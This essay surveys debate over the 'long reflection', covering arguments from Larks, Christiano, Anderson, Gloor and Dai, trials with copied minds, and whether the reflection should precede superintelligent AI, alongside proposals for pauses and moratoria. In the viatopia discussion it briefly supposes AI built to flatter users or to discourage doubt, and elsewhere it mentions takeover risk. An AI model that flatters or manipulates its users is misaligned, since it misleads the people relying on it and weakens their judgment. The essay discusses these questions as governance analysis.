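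A bargain over how to divide space might be easier to reach early than late. Most people now would probably be content with a comfortable life on Earth and would ask little in return for giving up distant galaxies. Once they are so rich that comfort costs them almost nothing, they may want the galaxies too. But an early bargain would be an irreversible choice of the kind the long reflection would postpone, and people would have to make it before they knew what they wanted the galaxies for.

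## Whether reflection works without action and competition

Working out what to do with the galaxies may take more than thought. People usually test their ideas by acting on them, and bad harvests, lost customers and stronger rivals force them to correct some of their mistakes. A long delay in acting could weaken this pressure.

### The stagnation argument

A writer using the name Larks warns that restrictions on physical progress "could undermine our rationality and capability for moral progress" (*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, 2022). The post appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. Its argument has three premises.

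1. Practical constraints train people to think clearly and reward those who do.
2. The long reflection would remove many of those constraints.
3. Without them, ideas spread more because they are appealing or bring status than because they are true.
4. So a long delay could make people worse at thinking, including about morality.

In support of the first premise, Larks points out that a tribe can become only so self-destructive before it can no longer hunt. War later favoured groups that understood the world, and commerce rewards firms that know what their customters want. Larks gives two reasons why these pressures could also improve moral thinking, even though winning a war or a market does not show anyone what is right. Some moral truths may depend closely on facts, such as what happens when people are free to make their own choices. And a society that does a lot of engineering will respect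 logic and practise following chains of reasoning, which also helps its moral philosophers.

The third premise draws on Richard Dawkins's theory of memes, ideas that compete to spread from one mind to another. An idea can spread because it helps its believers survive, but also because it is fun to believe, makes people look good, helps them demand resources together, or makes disagreement shameful. Larks expects survival to matter less and these other advantages to matter more if wars stop, governments limit populations, and nobody can leave for space.

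Larks's main example is the university, where political ideas that Larks considers largely indifferent to truth have taken hold more firmly than in business. A company loses money if it chooses staff for their opinions rather than their work, but a university department may lose nothing. Larks also mentions Japan, which shut out most of the world from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance in that time.

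Neither example is strong evidence. Japan lost contact with foreign ideas as well as foreign rivals, but a worldwide reflection would not cut people off from one another's ideas. Mathematicians face hardly any commercial pressure, yet they keep very high standards because they can check one another's proofs. A field seems to need some reliable way to catch errors, and the profit motive is only one such way. Moral philosophy has no check as reliable as a proof, though, so Larks's worry is more serious there than in most subjects.

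Larks also worries about the end of economic growth. In a growing economy, people can get ahead by producing more. If output stops growing, one person can gain only if another loses, so people put more effort into politics. They then use moral arguments to claim the larger share they had already decided they deserve.

This part of the argument assumes almost no growth, which neither Ord nor MacAskill proposes. Larks admits that the proposal may not forbid growth, but thinks future generations could easily read it as doing so. If companies keep competing and engineers keep building, the second premise is much weaker.

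Growth at modern rates would have to stop early in a 10,000-year reflection. Mistakes still have consequences in an economy that has stopped growing, since a farmer who plants at the wrong time loses the crop. Much of the philosophical progress that Ord cites also came before modern economic growth began. But those centuries were full of wars, so they do not show that people would keep thinking well in a society that was both peaceful and stagnant.

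### What competition corrects

The surviving part of the argument is mainly about competition between whole societies, which the long reflection would deliberately restrain. Hanson thinks the modern world already has too little such competition. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he holds that selection between cultures does more than selection within them to keep them suited to their surroundings. There are far fewer cultures now than a few centuries ago, and with less war and famine they face much weaker selection. They therefore drift, and Hanson sees falling birth rates as one result. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that people who hope to achieve anything through their descendants need a culture that lasts.

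But a culture can last without being good. Competition exposes practical mistakes, such as growing sugar inefficiently, much better than moral ones, such as enslaving the people who grow it. The historian Allen Guelzo, discussing Seymour Drescher's work on abolition, writes that plantation slavery seemed economically ideal for certain crops and climates. Early experiments with emancipation in Haiti and Sierra Leone had also been discouraging, but British abolitionists went ahead anyway.

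In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants people to work out their values without letting conflict determine the result, but he calls competition "an important sanity-check on our deliberation". He imagines a community whose bad habits of thought lead it to get facts wrong and reach insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. Better-informed rivals would normally overtake it, but if everyone's share of resources were secure, the community could put those conclusions into practice on an enormous scale.

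In the discussion of that essay, Wei Dai suggested that most people might fail in this way without competition. Modern standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become richer. People also use beliefs, like clothes, to signal things about themselves, so standards of argument could drift as fashions do. Dai expected failures of deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

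Christiano guessed that 20% of the value would be lost. Half of this loss would come from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and competition might prevent half of those. It would do little about the rest. On his figures, competition could raise the share of value that people achieve from 80% to about 85%. That gain is far larger than the loss of galaxies during a delay, but competition can also lead to war. An extra 6% chance of existential catastrophe would cancel the gain, since 0.94 × 85% ≈ 80%.

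Christiano thinks careful people could get some of the benefit of competition without the danger. They could look for choices that would make them lose to rivals in a harsher world, and ask whether they still wanted to make those choices. States could also compete to be good places to live instead of fighting.

### Learning by living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should be free to try different ways of life as long as they did not injure others. In a passage that Lee quotes in *Experiments in Living*, Mill wrote that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically".

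Mill's upbringing was an experiment of this kind. His father raised him on the ideas of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and Mill made reforming the world his purpose. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls asking himself in 1826, when he was 20, whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted months. His teachers had tried to use praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the good of others, and he concluded that his training in analysis had worn those associations away. A passage in a memoir moved him to tears and began his recovery, and Wordsworth's poems later helped.

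Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in a 1991 paper, treated this episode as a valid test of a conception of the good. Mill had lived by Bentham's theory, and it offered no remedy for his crisis. But he still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, so the test refuted less than it might seem to. He now thought that reaching happiness required aiming at something else, and that cultivating the feelings was more important than he had believed. He says that he was already in a dull state of nerves when he asked himself the question, so his low mood may have produced the answer.

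Groups can run experiments too. Schliesser describes the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's version, in which people with different values keep discovering new ways to live together. In the early nineteenth century, the reformer Robert Owen ran a much more controlled experiment at New Lanark, a Scottish mill village. He gave workers better housing and replaced early child labour with schooling, and the business was very profitable. Owen declared his principles "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances", but he published no detailed data. The village also taught children those principles from a very early age, so their approval as adults would have been poor evidence that he was right. The organisers of a long reflection could similarly teach the whole world their principles and then mistake people's approval for evidence that those principles were right.

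Anderson's main case study is the abolition of slavery. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode, she discusses the French philosopher Condorcet. He opposed slavery but thought most people born into it should wait decades for their freedom, so that the economy would not collapse and slaveholders would not lose their fortunes. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. Anderson sees in this a racial bias that careful thinking had failed to remove. Religious devotion was not enough to prevent moral error either. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the slave trader John Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade until later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

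Anderson thinks moral principles must be ones that everybody could accept, and that philosophers cannot work out on their own which principles those are. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were content, but enslaved people showed otherwise by escaping, breaking tools and writing about their suffering. She argues that powerful people can ignore criticism until protest disrupts their ordinary lives, as strikes and boycotts did during the American civil rights movement.

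Emancipation then raised the question of what freedom would mean in practice. Britain's colonial secretary called it a "mighty experiment" in 1833, and about 800,000 people became free the following year, according to Gabriel. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people contested the terms of their work and won more freedom than they would have had if the moral arguments of many white abolitionists had decided the matter.

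In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging moral changes by the process that produced them. If people changed their norms because they had reduced their biases or tried a new way of living, that is some reason to think the new norms are better. This partly answers the worry that people approve of past changes only because those changes shaped their values. But somebody still has to distinguish learning from propaganda, and the history of slavery alone cannot show that experiments usually improve morality. Enslaved people already knew, without any experiment, that slavery was bad for them, and other people needed to take notice.

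If Anderson is right, a long reflection made up mostly of debate would do worst where the people with a complaint have little power. It would need to allow protests that seriously inconvenience those in charge. An authority strong enough to enforce the delay might see such protests as a threat to the delay.

### A world without urgent causes

During the long reflection, a whole civilisation could face Mill's question about how he would feel after every reform had succeeded. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor calls this problem a "lack of morally urgent causes". He cites an essay by Nate Soares, who thinks a kind of desperation drives people to change the world. Such people would gladly devote their lives to the world's hundredth biggest problem, but there are 99 bigger ones to deal with first. Gloor expects that people with nobody to rescue would be less likely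 to build their identities around a cause. Reflecting on their values might feel more like writing the novel they had always wanted to write than carrying out a mission.

This could change the conclusions they reach. Someone who has spent twenty years campaigning against factory farms may come to believe that preventing suffering matters most. If the same person had grown up after the last farm closed, suffering might seem abstract, and they might care more about beauty or discovery. Gloor does not think either outcome is better in itself. Seeing suffering up close can teach people how bad it is, but campaigners also have reasons to simplify, and they may find it painful to doubt a cause that has become part of who they are.

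Gloor raises a similar possibility about competition. The need to compete may discourage people from adopting values they could not bring themselves to act on in everyday life. Without that need, their values could become more extreme.

He describes a place where a person can reflect while the outside world is on hold. Ord's proposal would not stop ordinary life, so people would still fall ill and treat one another unjustly. The problem would grow if a rich and peaceful civilisation gradually got rid of most hardship, but nobody should preserve misery to improve moral reflection. People who live with urgent problems now could leave detailed accounts of them, but reading about a famine would not give later generations the experience of trying to stop one.

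### What migration reveals

MacAskill's design includes some of the missing contact with experience. In the passages of *What We Owe the Future* that Larks quotes, MacAskill hopes to increase cultural and intellectual diversity and to have cultural evolution favour morally better societies, which need not be the fastest-growing ones. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. Larks replies that bad ideas can spread without either, since people may avoid a line of thought because they could lose friends over it, or rerun an analysis until it gives the result they expected.

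Different societies could try different ways of life, and fairly free migration would give some evidence of which were better for the people who moved. In Anderson's history, for example, slaves kept escaping to the North, while no comparable number of free workers went south asking to become slaves.

Suppose that people expect a life worth A if they stay and B if they leave, and that moving costs them c. They will move if

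B − A > c

When people move, we can infer that they expect to gain more than c, what they lose or risk by moving. People who stay may also expect to be better off elsewhere, but not by more than c. Escaping slaves risked terrible punishment, so their decision to go is evidence of a far greater difference between the two places than a move between neighbouring towns would be. Because the risk was so great, the fact that many others stayed was no evidence that they were content.

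But a place can attract migrants without being a better society overall. Larks imagines one society that raises many children and another that is very slightly happier but raises none. When the children grow up, they move to the second society, which makes it look better even though it could not survive without the first. A society that was good at extorting money from its neighbours could also look attractive.

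Some of those affected cannot move. A country might draw millions of people with high wages and cheap meat, but its chickens cannot leave, and future generations have no say. Migrants can also misjudge what they will like. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* distinguishes wanting something beforehand from enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. Migration mainly shows what people want beforehand. Researchers could learn more by counting how many migrants went home and asking those who stayed, ten years later, whether they were glad they came.

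Migration is therefore much better evidence of which societies make their own members miserable than of how decent societies rank. Population limits would weaken even the evidence of misery.

### A test case with new kinds of minds

If scientists learned to copy human minds into computers, a person living in a computer could split into ten copies in the morning, do ten days' work in one day and merge the copies' memories at night. Would it be good for most of civilisation to live like this?

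Argument could settle some of the question. Someone who believes that pain is equally bad whoever feels it cannot dismiss a copy's pain just because the copy will exist for only a day. Someone who wants every mind to have a vote must decide whether a person who splits into ten copies on election day gets ten votes. Argument could also show why it matters whether deleting a copy before it merges is more like forgetting a day or dying. But it might not show which comparison is right, and people could not learn from it what merging feels like.

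**A reversible trial** could help with that. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares moral judgments about unfamiliar situations to extending a trend line far beyond the data, and suggests proceeding in small steps with discussion after each. In such a trial, 100 volunteers might each split once into ten copies, making 1,000 copies in all. Each volunteer would agree beforehand, but some copies might change their minds. Gloor warns that people in such experiments, including copies of the person who set them up, may not want to cooperate.

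A decent trial would let any copy refuse to merge and go on living separately. Society could stop making copies at any time, but it could not fairly undo the copying it had already done. If 5% of 1,000 copies refused, the trial would have created 50 new people who might need support for centuries.

Even if none of 1,000 independent copies objected, researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate of objection was below about 0.3%. In a civilisation of a trillion copies, that would allow for nearly three billion unwilling ones. Copies of the same volunteer would probably react alike, so the trial might contain only about 100 independent cases. The upper limit would then be about 3%, or 30 billion copies.

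A town where people lived this way for several generations would show more, including whether they kept their friendships and how they brought up children. But if the town did well, its population might grow and demand political power, and eventually nobody could end the experiment without a war.

The only complete test of a civilisation run almost entirely by such minds and spread across many galaxies would be to create one, and nobody could undo that. People would have to decide based on argument and what they had learned from smaller trials. They could try it in one galaxy first, but Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away. Travelling there and sending back a first report would take at least five million years. By then about 0.1% of the galaxies now within reach would be out of range, and the settlers might refuse to stop.

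## Reflection before or after superintelligent AI

People may have far less than five million years for a long reflection, because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. If one of them succeeds before the reflection, the few people who train the AI may settle questions of value that Ord and MacAskill wanted to leave open. If the reflection comes first, somebody has to delay superintelligence for centuries, even though it may be only a few years away.

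### The order Ord and MacAskill had in mind

In *The Precipice*, Ord did not explicitly say whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligent AI, and readers asked him about this in 2020. One pointed out that preventing a disaster with AI might require choices that are hard to reverse, so people would need some idea of what to value before they had reflected. Another thought that a long reflection made sense only if nobody ever built a human-level AI that shared human aims. With such an AI, people would have little reflecting left to do, and its help would make the rest too quick to count as long. Most of the reflection would therefore have to happen before anyone built the AI.

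When Wei Dai asked again in 2026, Ord answered plainly this time under *The Long (Self-)Correction*: "I did envisage it as being pre-ASI [artificial superintelligence]". He thought MacAskill had too. Part of his reason is that nobody has to run the risk of building superintelligence. He said that in an ideally managed world, people would develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica.

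MacAskill's remarks from 2018 fit this less well. The reflection he described to Wiblin and Harris would have "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" to draw on. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, his host suggested that people would first solve the technical problem of controlling AI, on the way to human-level AI and perhaps superintelligence, and learn to coordinate globally, and would then spend a long period on philosophy. MacAskill agreed that "then comes the million years of philosophy". He also talked about AI systems running the economy before anyone had worked out what is right.

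Ord could still be right about him. People might become far more intelligent by enhancing themselves, and AI might run an economy without surpassing the best humans at everything. But a civilisation that hands its economy to AI and asks AI for new moral arguments is much closer to superintelligence than one that relies on theorem provers. It would have to go thousands of years without building superintelligence, despite nearly knowing how.

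### If superintelligence comes first

Superintelligence might make the reflection much quicker. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, as MacAskill once imagined, would do 100 trillion years of thinking. Ten billion AI systems, each thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person, could do as much in ten years. This speed is invented, but if anything like it is possible, a thorough inquiry need not take long.

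MacAskill wanted people to judge the arguments, but they would still think at their old speed. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked listeners to imagine that the technology of the past hundred years had arrived in ten. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day instead of thirteen. According to MacAskill, Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, said that with only 24 hours, the Americans would probably have acted much more aggressively.

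In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. The long reflection would postpone some of these decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave them to future AI systems. For example, a race for resources in space might be over before anyone had an AI they trusted to judge who should own them.

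The builders would also influence how everyone else reflected. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that a handful of people inside AI companies now decide how AI systems respond to millions of users who ask about politics, ethics and their private lives. He expects people to let these systems make more and more of their decisions. The choices companies make now could also set a precedent for superintelligence, so drafting an AI's guiding principles would be "like writing instructions to god".

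MacAskill wants AI to help people think about their values and consider others, without promoting a particular moral view. This modest aim depends on the AI's builders wanting to encourage reflection. A company could earn more from an AI that flattered its users, and a ruler might prefer one that discouraged doubt.

MacAskill's worry about dictators applies here too. He would prefer that a coalition of democracies build superintelligence rather than one democracy alone. If each of five countries had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and those chances were independent, all five would do so in only about one case in 3,000. The chances would not be independent, since the same technology would put pressure on every government. But five governments would still have an interest in refusing to build an AI that obeyed one head of state.

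### Viatopia as a plan for the transition

MacAskill now writes mainly about a world in which superintelligence is coming. His January 2026 Forethought essay is about viatopia, an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future. It opens with the companies racing to build superintelligence, and he complains that almost nobody has described a good society for after it arrives. In the 2025 interview, he had said that he too had "no clue what that good society looks like."

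In the essay, he compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection need not be the only kind of higher ground. A society might count as a viatopia without postponing anything for thousands of years if, for instance, power was widely shared and its institutions could correct their own mistakes.

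MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians decide what the ideal society would be and aim straight for it. He thinks their record is terrible, because generation after generation has been confident in ideals that later generations found appalling. Others reject any grand destination and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar outlook "protopianism".

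MacAskill has more sympathy for the piecemeal approach, but he thinks it will fail when many huge problems arrive together and people have to choose between them. For example, they may have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who only fixes the nearest problem might take the quick benefits and damage the long-term future.

Viatopia doesn't obviously settle that question either. His list of things that would benefit any society includes both abundance and low catastrophic risk, but he has not yet explained how to rank them when they conflict. A follower of Popper could also reply that the race to build superintelligence is the most urgent problem, and deal with that first.

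MacAskill and Ord may disagree less about the order of events than their proposals suggest. Ord was describing what an ideally managed world would do, while MacAskill was trying to prepare for a transition he believes has already begun. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours slowing that transition down.

### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai's alternative, like Ord's, comes before superintelligence. Dai suggested the name "Long Self-Correction" because "reflection" makes it sound as if people merely need more time to think. In Dai's view they are not yet fit to build superintelligence, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. The post of July 2026 lists eight flaws, *The Long (Self-)Correction*:

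1. People have no workable moral framework, since the main theories all have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are at either, despite overwhelming evidence.
4. Morality in practice is partly a contest for status, in which careful thought usually earns no credit and may even count against people.
5. People care a great deal about power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, but they rarely discuss this when they plan for the future.
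6. They are easy to manipulate, and can also lead themselves astray, through flattery, clever arguments, infatuation, hero worship or spirituality.
7. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to begin fixing many of the other flaws.
8. They don't see how human flaws and the dangers of AI fit together, so they put too much trust in partial solutions, such as an obedient AI or victory for the right people in the race to build it.

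Dai chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI or with more intelligent people. The sixth is a particular problem for plans to reflect after superintelligence arrives. Even if an AI produced excellent arguments, people who are easily misled would have to distinguish them from merely persuasive ones.

Dai is hopeful because humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time. If they preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and give no one the power to permanently derail it, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe.

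This is a thin basis for confidence, as Dai admits with the word "mysteriously". People who don't know what caused the progress can't be sure which conditions to preserve. One commenter thinks technology explains it. In this view, machines made slavery less useful, and television gave famous people more reason to avoid seeming cruel. If that is right, morality improved because incentives changed, and another thousand years might bring no improvement unless incentives kept changing in a helpful direction.

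Ord nevertheless endorsed both ideas and called them "parts of the same thing". He had always pictured the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society improved morality. Dai's list describes abilities that people would need to improve along the way. Ord would add scientific knowledge about what is physically achievable and what each route would require. However, he was not wholly convinced, and said he wasn't sure how to make sense of the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. There is no other species, and so far no agreed set of correct answers, to compare them with.

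Another commenter disputed much of the list, arguing that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Dai cites as a case of overconfidence, looks more like fraud combined with bad incentives. The desire for status may also be what gets most people to do anything useful, so removing it could be a mistake. The commenter thinks the real obstacle is that humanity is bad at coordinating on a large scale, a weakness Dai had mentioned but deliberately left off the list. It may belong at the top, because without better coordination nobody could delay superintelligence long enough to correct anything else.

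Dai doubts that people could build a working viatopia either. They would first have to discover the right way to deliberate about values, and it would have to be so convincing that everyone accepted it. That standard is very demanding, and if it applies to viatopia, it also seems to apply to the Long Self-Correction, since people would have to agree on which changes counted as corrections.

### The delays now on offer

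Some forecasters think superintelligence could be very close. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

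In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best humans in the world. They had changed their forecasts by 10 November. Until then, the most bullish of them had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

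Such a system might fall short of superintelligence but could help to build it. Ord told Wiblin in July that AI improving AI probably won't cause an explosion in capabilities. But even on his median date of 2038, people would have only about twelve years to organise a delay that he thinks should ideally last thousands of years.

Industry leaders propose much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up, but writes that "Progress will still seem fast". He opposes a general pause, and argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them, and rejects the idea that AI carries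 a fixed chance of disaster.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposed a law in November that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait of its own and was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A wait of this kind delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it. If a company needed ten more generations of models to reach superintelligence, ten waits of 90 days would add about two and a half years. Anthropic's own rule would add less than five months.

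These waits could still prevent a catastrophe if the company used them to discover that a model was dangerous, but they would do very little about the flaws on Dai's list. Suppose that each of the eight flaws had a 50% chance of causing a permanent disaster if people built superintelligence today, that the chances were independent, and that 50 years of work halved each chance. The table shows the chance of avoiding disaster after delays of different lengths.

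| Delay before superintelligence | Chance that none of the eight flaws causes a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39% |
| 90 days | 0.40% |
| 50 years | 10% |
| 100 years | 34% |
| 200 years | 78% |
| 300 years | 94% |

These figures are invented and deliberately gloomy. They illustrate why someone with Dai's worries would see little point in waiting a few months. When several problems could each ruin the outcome, the odds don't improve much until people make progress on all of them. According to a post in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, some of the risks from AI, other than a takeover, probably need a pause of several decades.

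The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a longer slowdown in mind than Amodei does. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", which the group's Daniel Kokotajlo explained in a July 2026 interview. The United States and China would agree to slow AI development, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. Ord also wants reversibility from the long reflection, but people living through Plan A would see faster change than in any earlier period of history and have little of the quiet he hoped for.

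The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than any of these waiting periods. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would come closest to creating the conditions for Ord's order of events, at least in the United States. But a ban would not by itself start a reflection, and other countries could keep working toward superintelligent AI.

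### Whether a short delay could grow

MacAskill has suggested starting with a short delay that governments might accept. The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once a panel of experts judged that progress was about to become explosive. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. If a month was too short, the delegates could extend the convention, or agree to put off particular irreversible steps such as claiming resources in space.

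He told Wiblin in February that the convention that drafted the US Constitution is a useful model for viatopia. It locked in a way of making decisions that left room for experiment, and did not try to lock in a particular outcome. An AI convention that followed this example could create a lasting body with the power to renew the delay while people kept thinking.

But a month-long pause is feasible because a country several months ahead of its rivals can stop for that long and keep its lead. A much longer pause, such as a century, requires the rivals to stop as well, and to prove that they have.

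Frequent renewals would be fragile too. Suppose that governments had to renew the delay every 90 days and had a 99% chance of agreeing each time. Over a century they would have to agree about 406 times in a row, and the chance of that is

0.99⁴⁰⁶ ≈ 1.7%

Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because people expect a pause to end by itself, whereas a moratorium continues until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. A deadlock would therefore prolong a moratorium. Ord thinks humanity has established neither that superintelligence would be safe nor that anyone has the legitimate authority to create it.

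Ord admits that the public might turn against the moratorium, that computing power could pile up while it lasted, and that many companies might wait just below the forbidden level, ready to race as soon as it ended. He suggests that governments could reduce these risks by restricting the few firms that make essential equipment for chip factories. A moratorium might also become easier to keep over time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence.

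Ord uses the Cold War as an example of how countries could check that nobody was cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half and pulled the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Rival countries could similarly destroy equal amounts of AI computing power. He thinks people who call verification impossible have often spent less than a day thinking about it.

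He also hopes that people could come to see building superintelligence as wrong. Around 1900, many intellectuals expected that once scientists could change the genetic make-up of future generations, everyone would do it. Scientists gained much of that ability, but people largely stopped wanting to use it. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a country that refused to build superintelligence might fear giving up all its military and commercial power, while refusing to clone people meant giving up very little.

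Commercial interests could keep the delays short. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. Amodei wants a law, which answers part of this objection, but a leading company would still have helped choose how long everyone had to wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect a 14-day wait to cost the company much, but they would probably react differently to a 14-year one.

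The supporters of a delay also want it for different reasons. One commenter on Dai's post defends leaving the purpose of an AI pause open, since people who disagree about the solution can all agree that they need time. This makes a pause easier to start but harder to turn into a long reflection, because those who want time to make AI safe would have no further reason to wait once they believed they had succeeded. For Ord, the reflection can begin only after safety is achieved. He would have to persuade them to keep waiting while people worked out what is valuable, just when they thought they could have the cures and wealth that Amodei promises.
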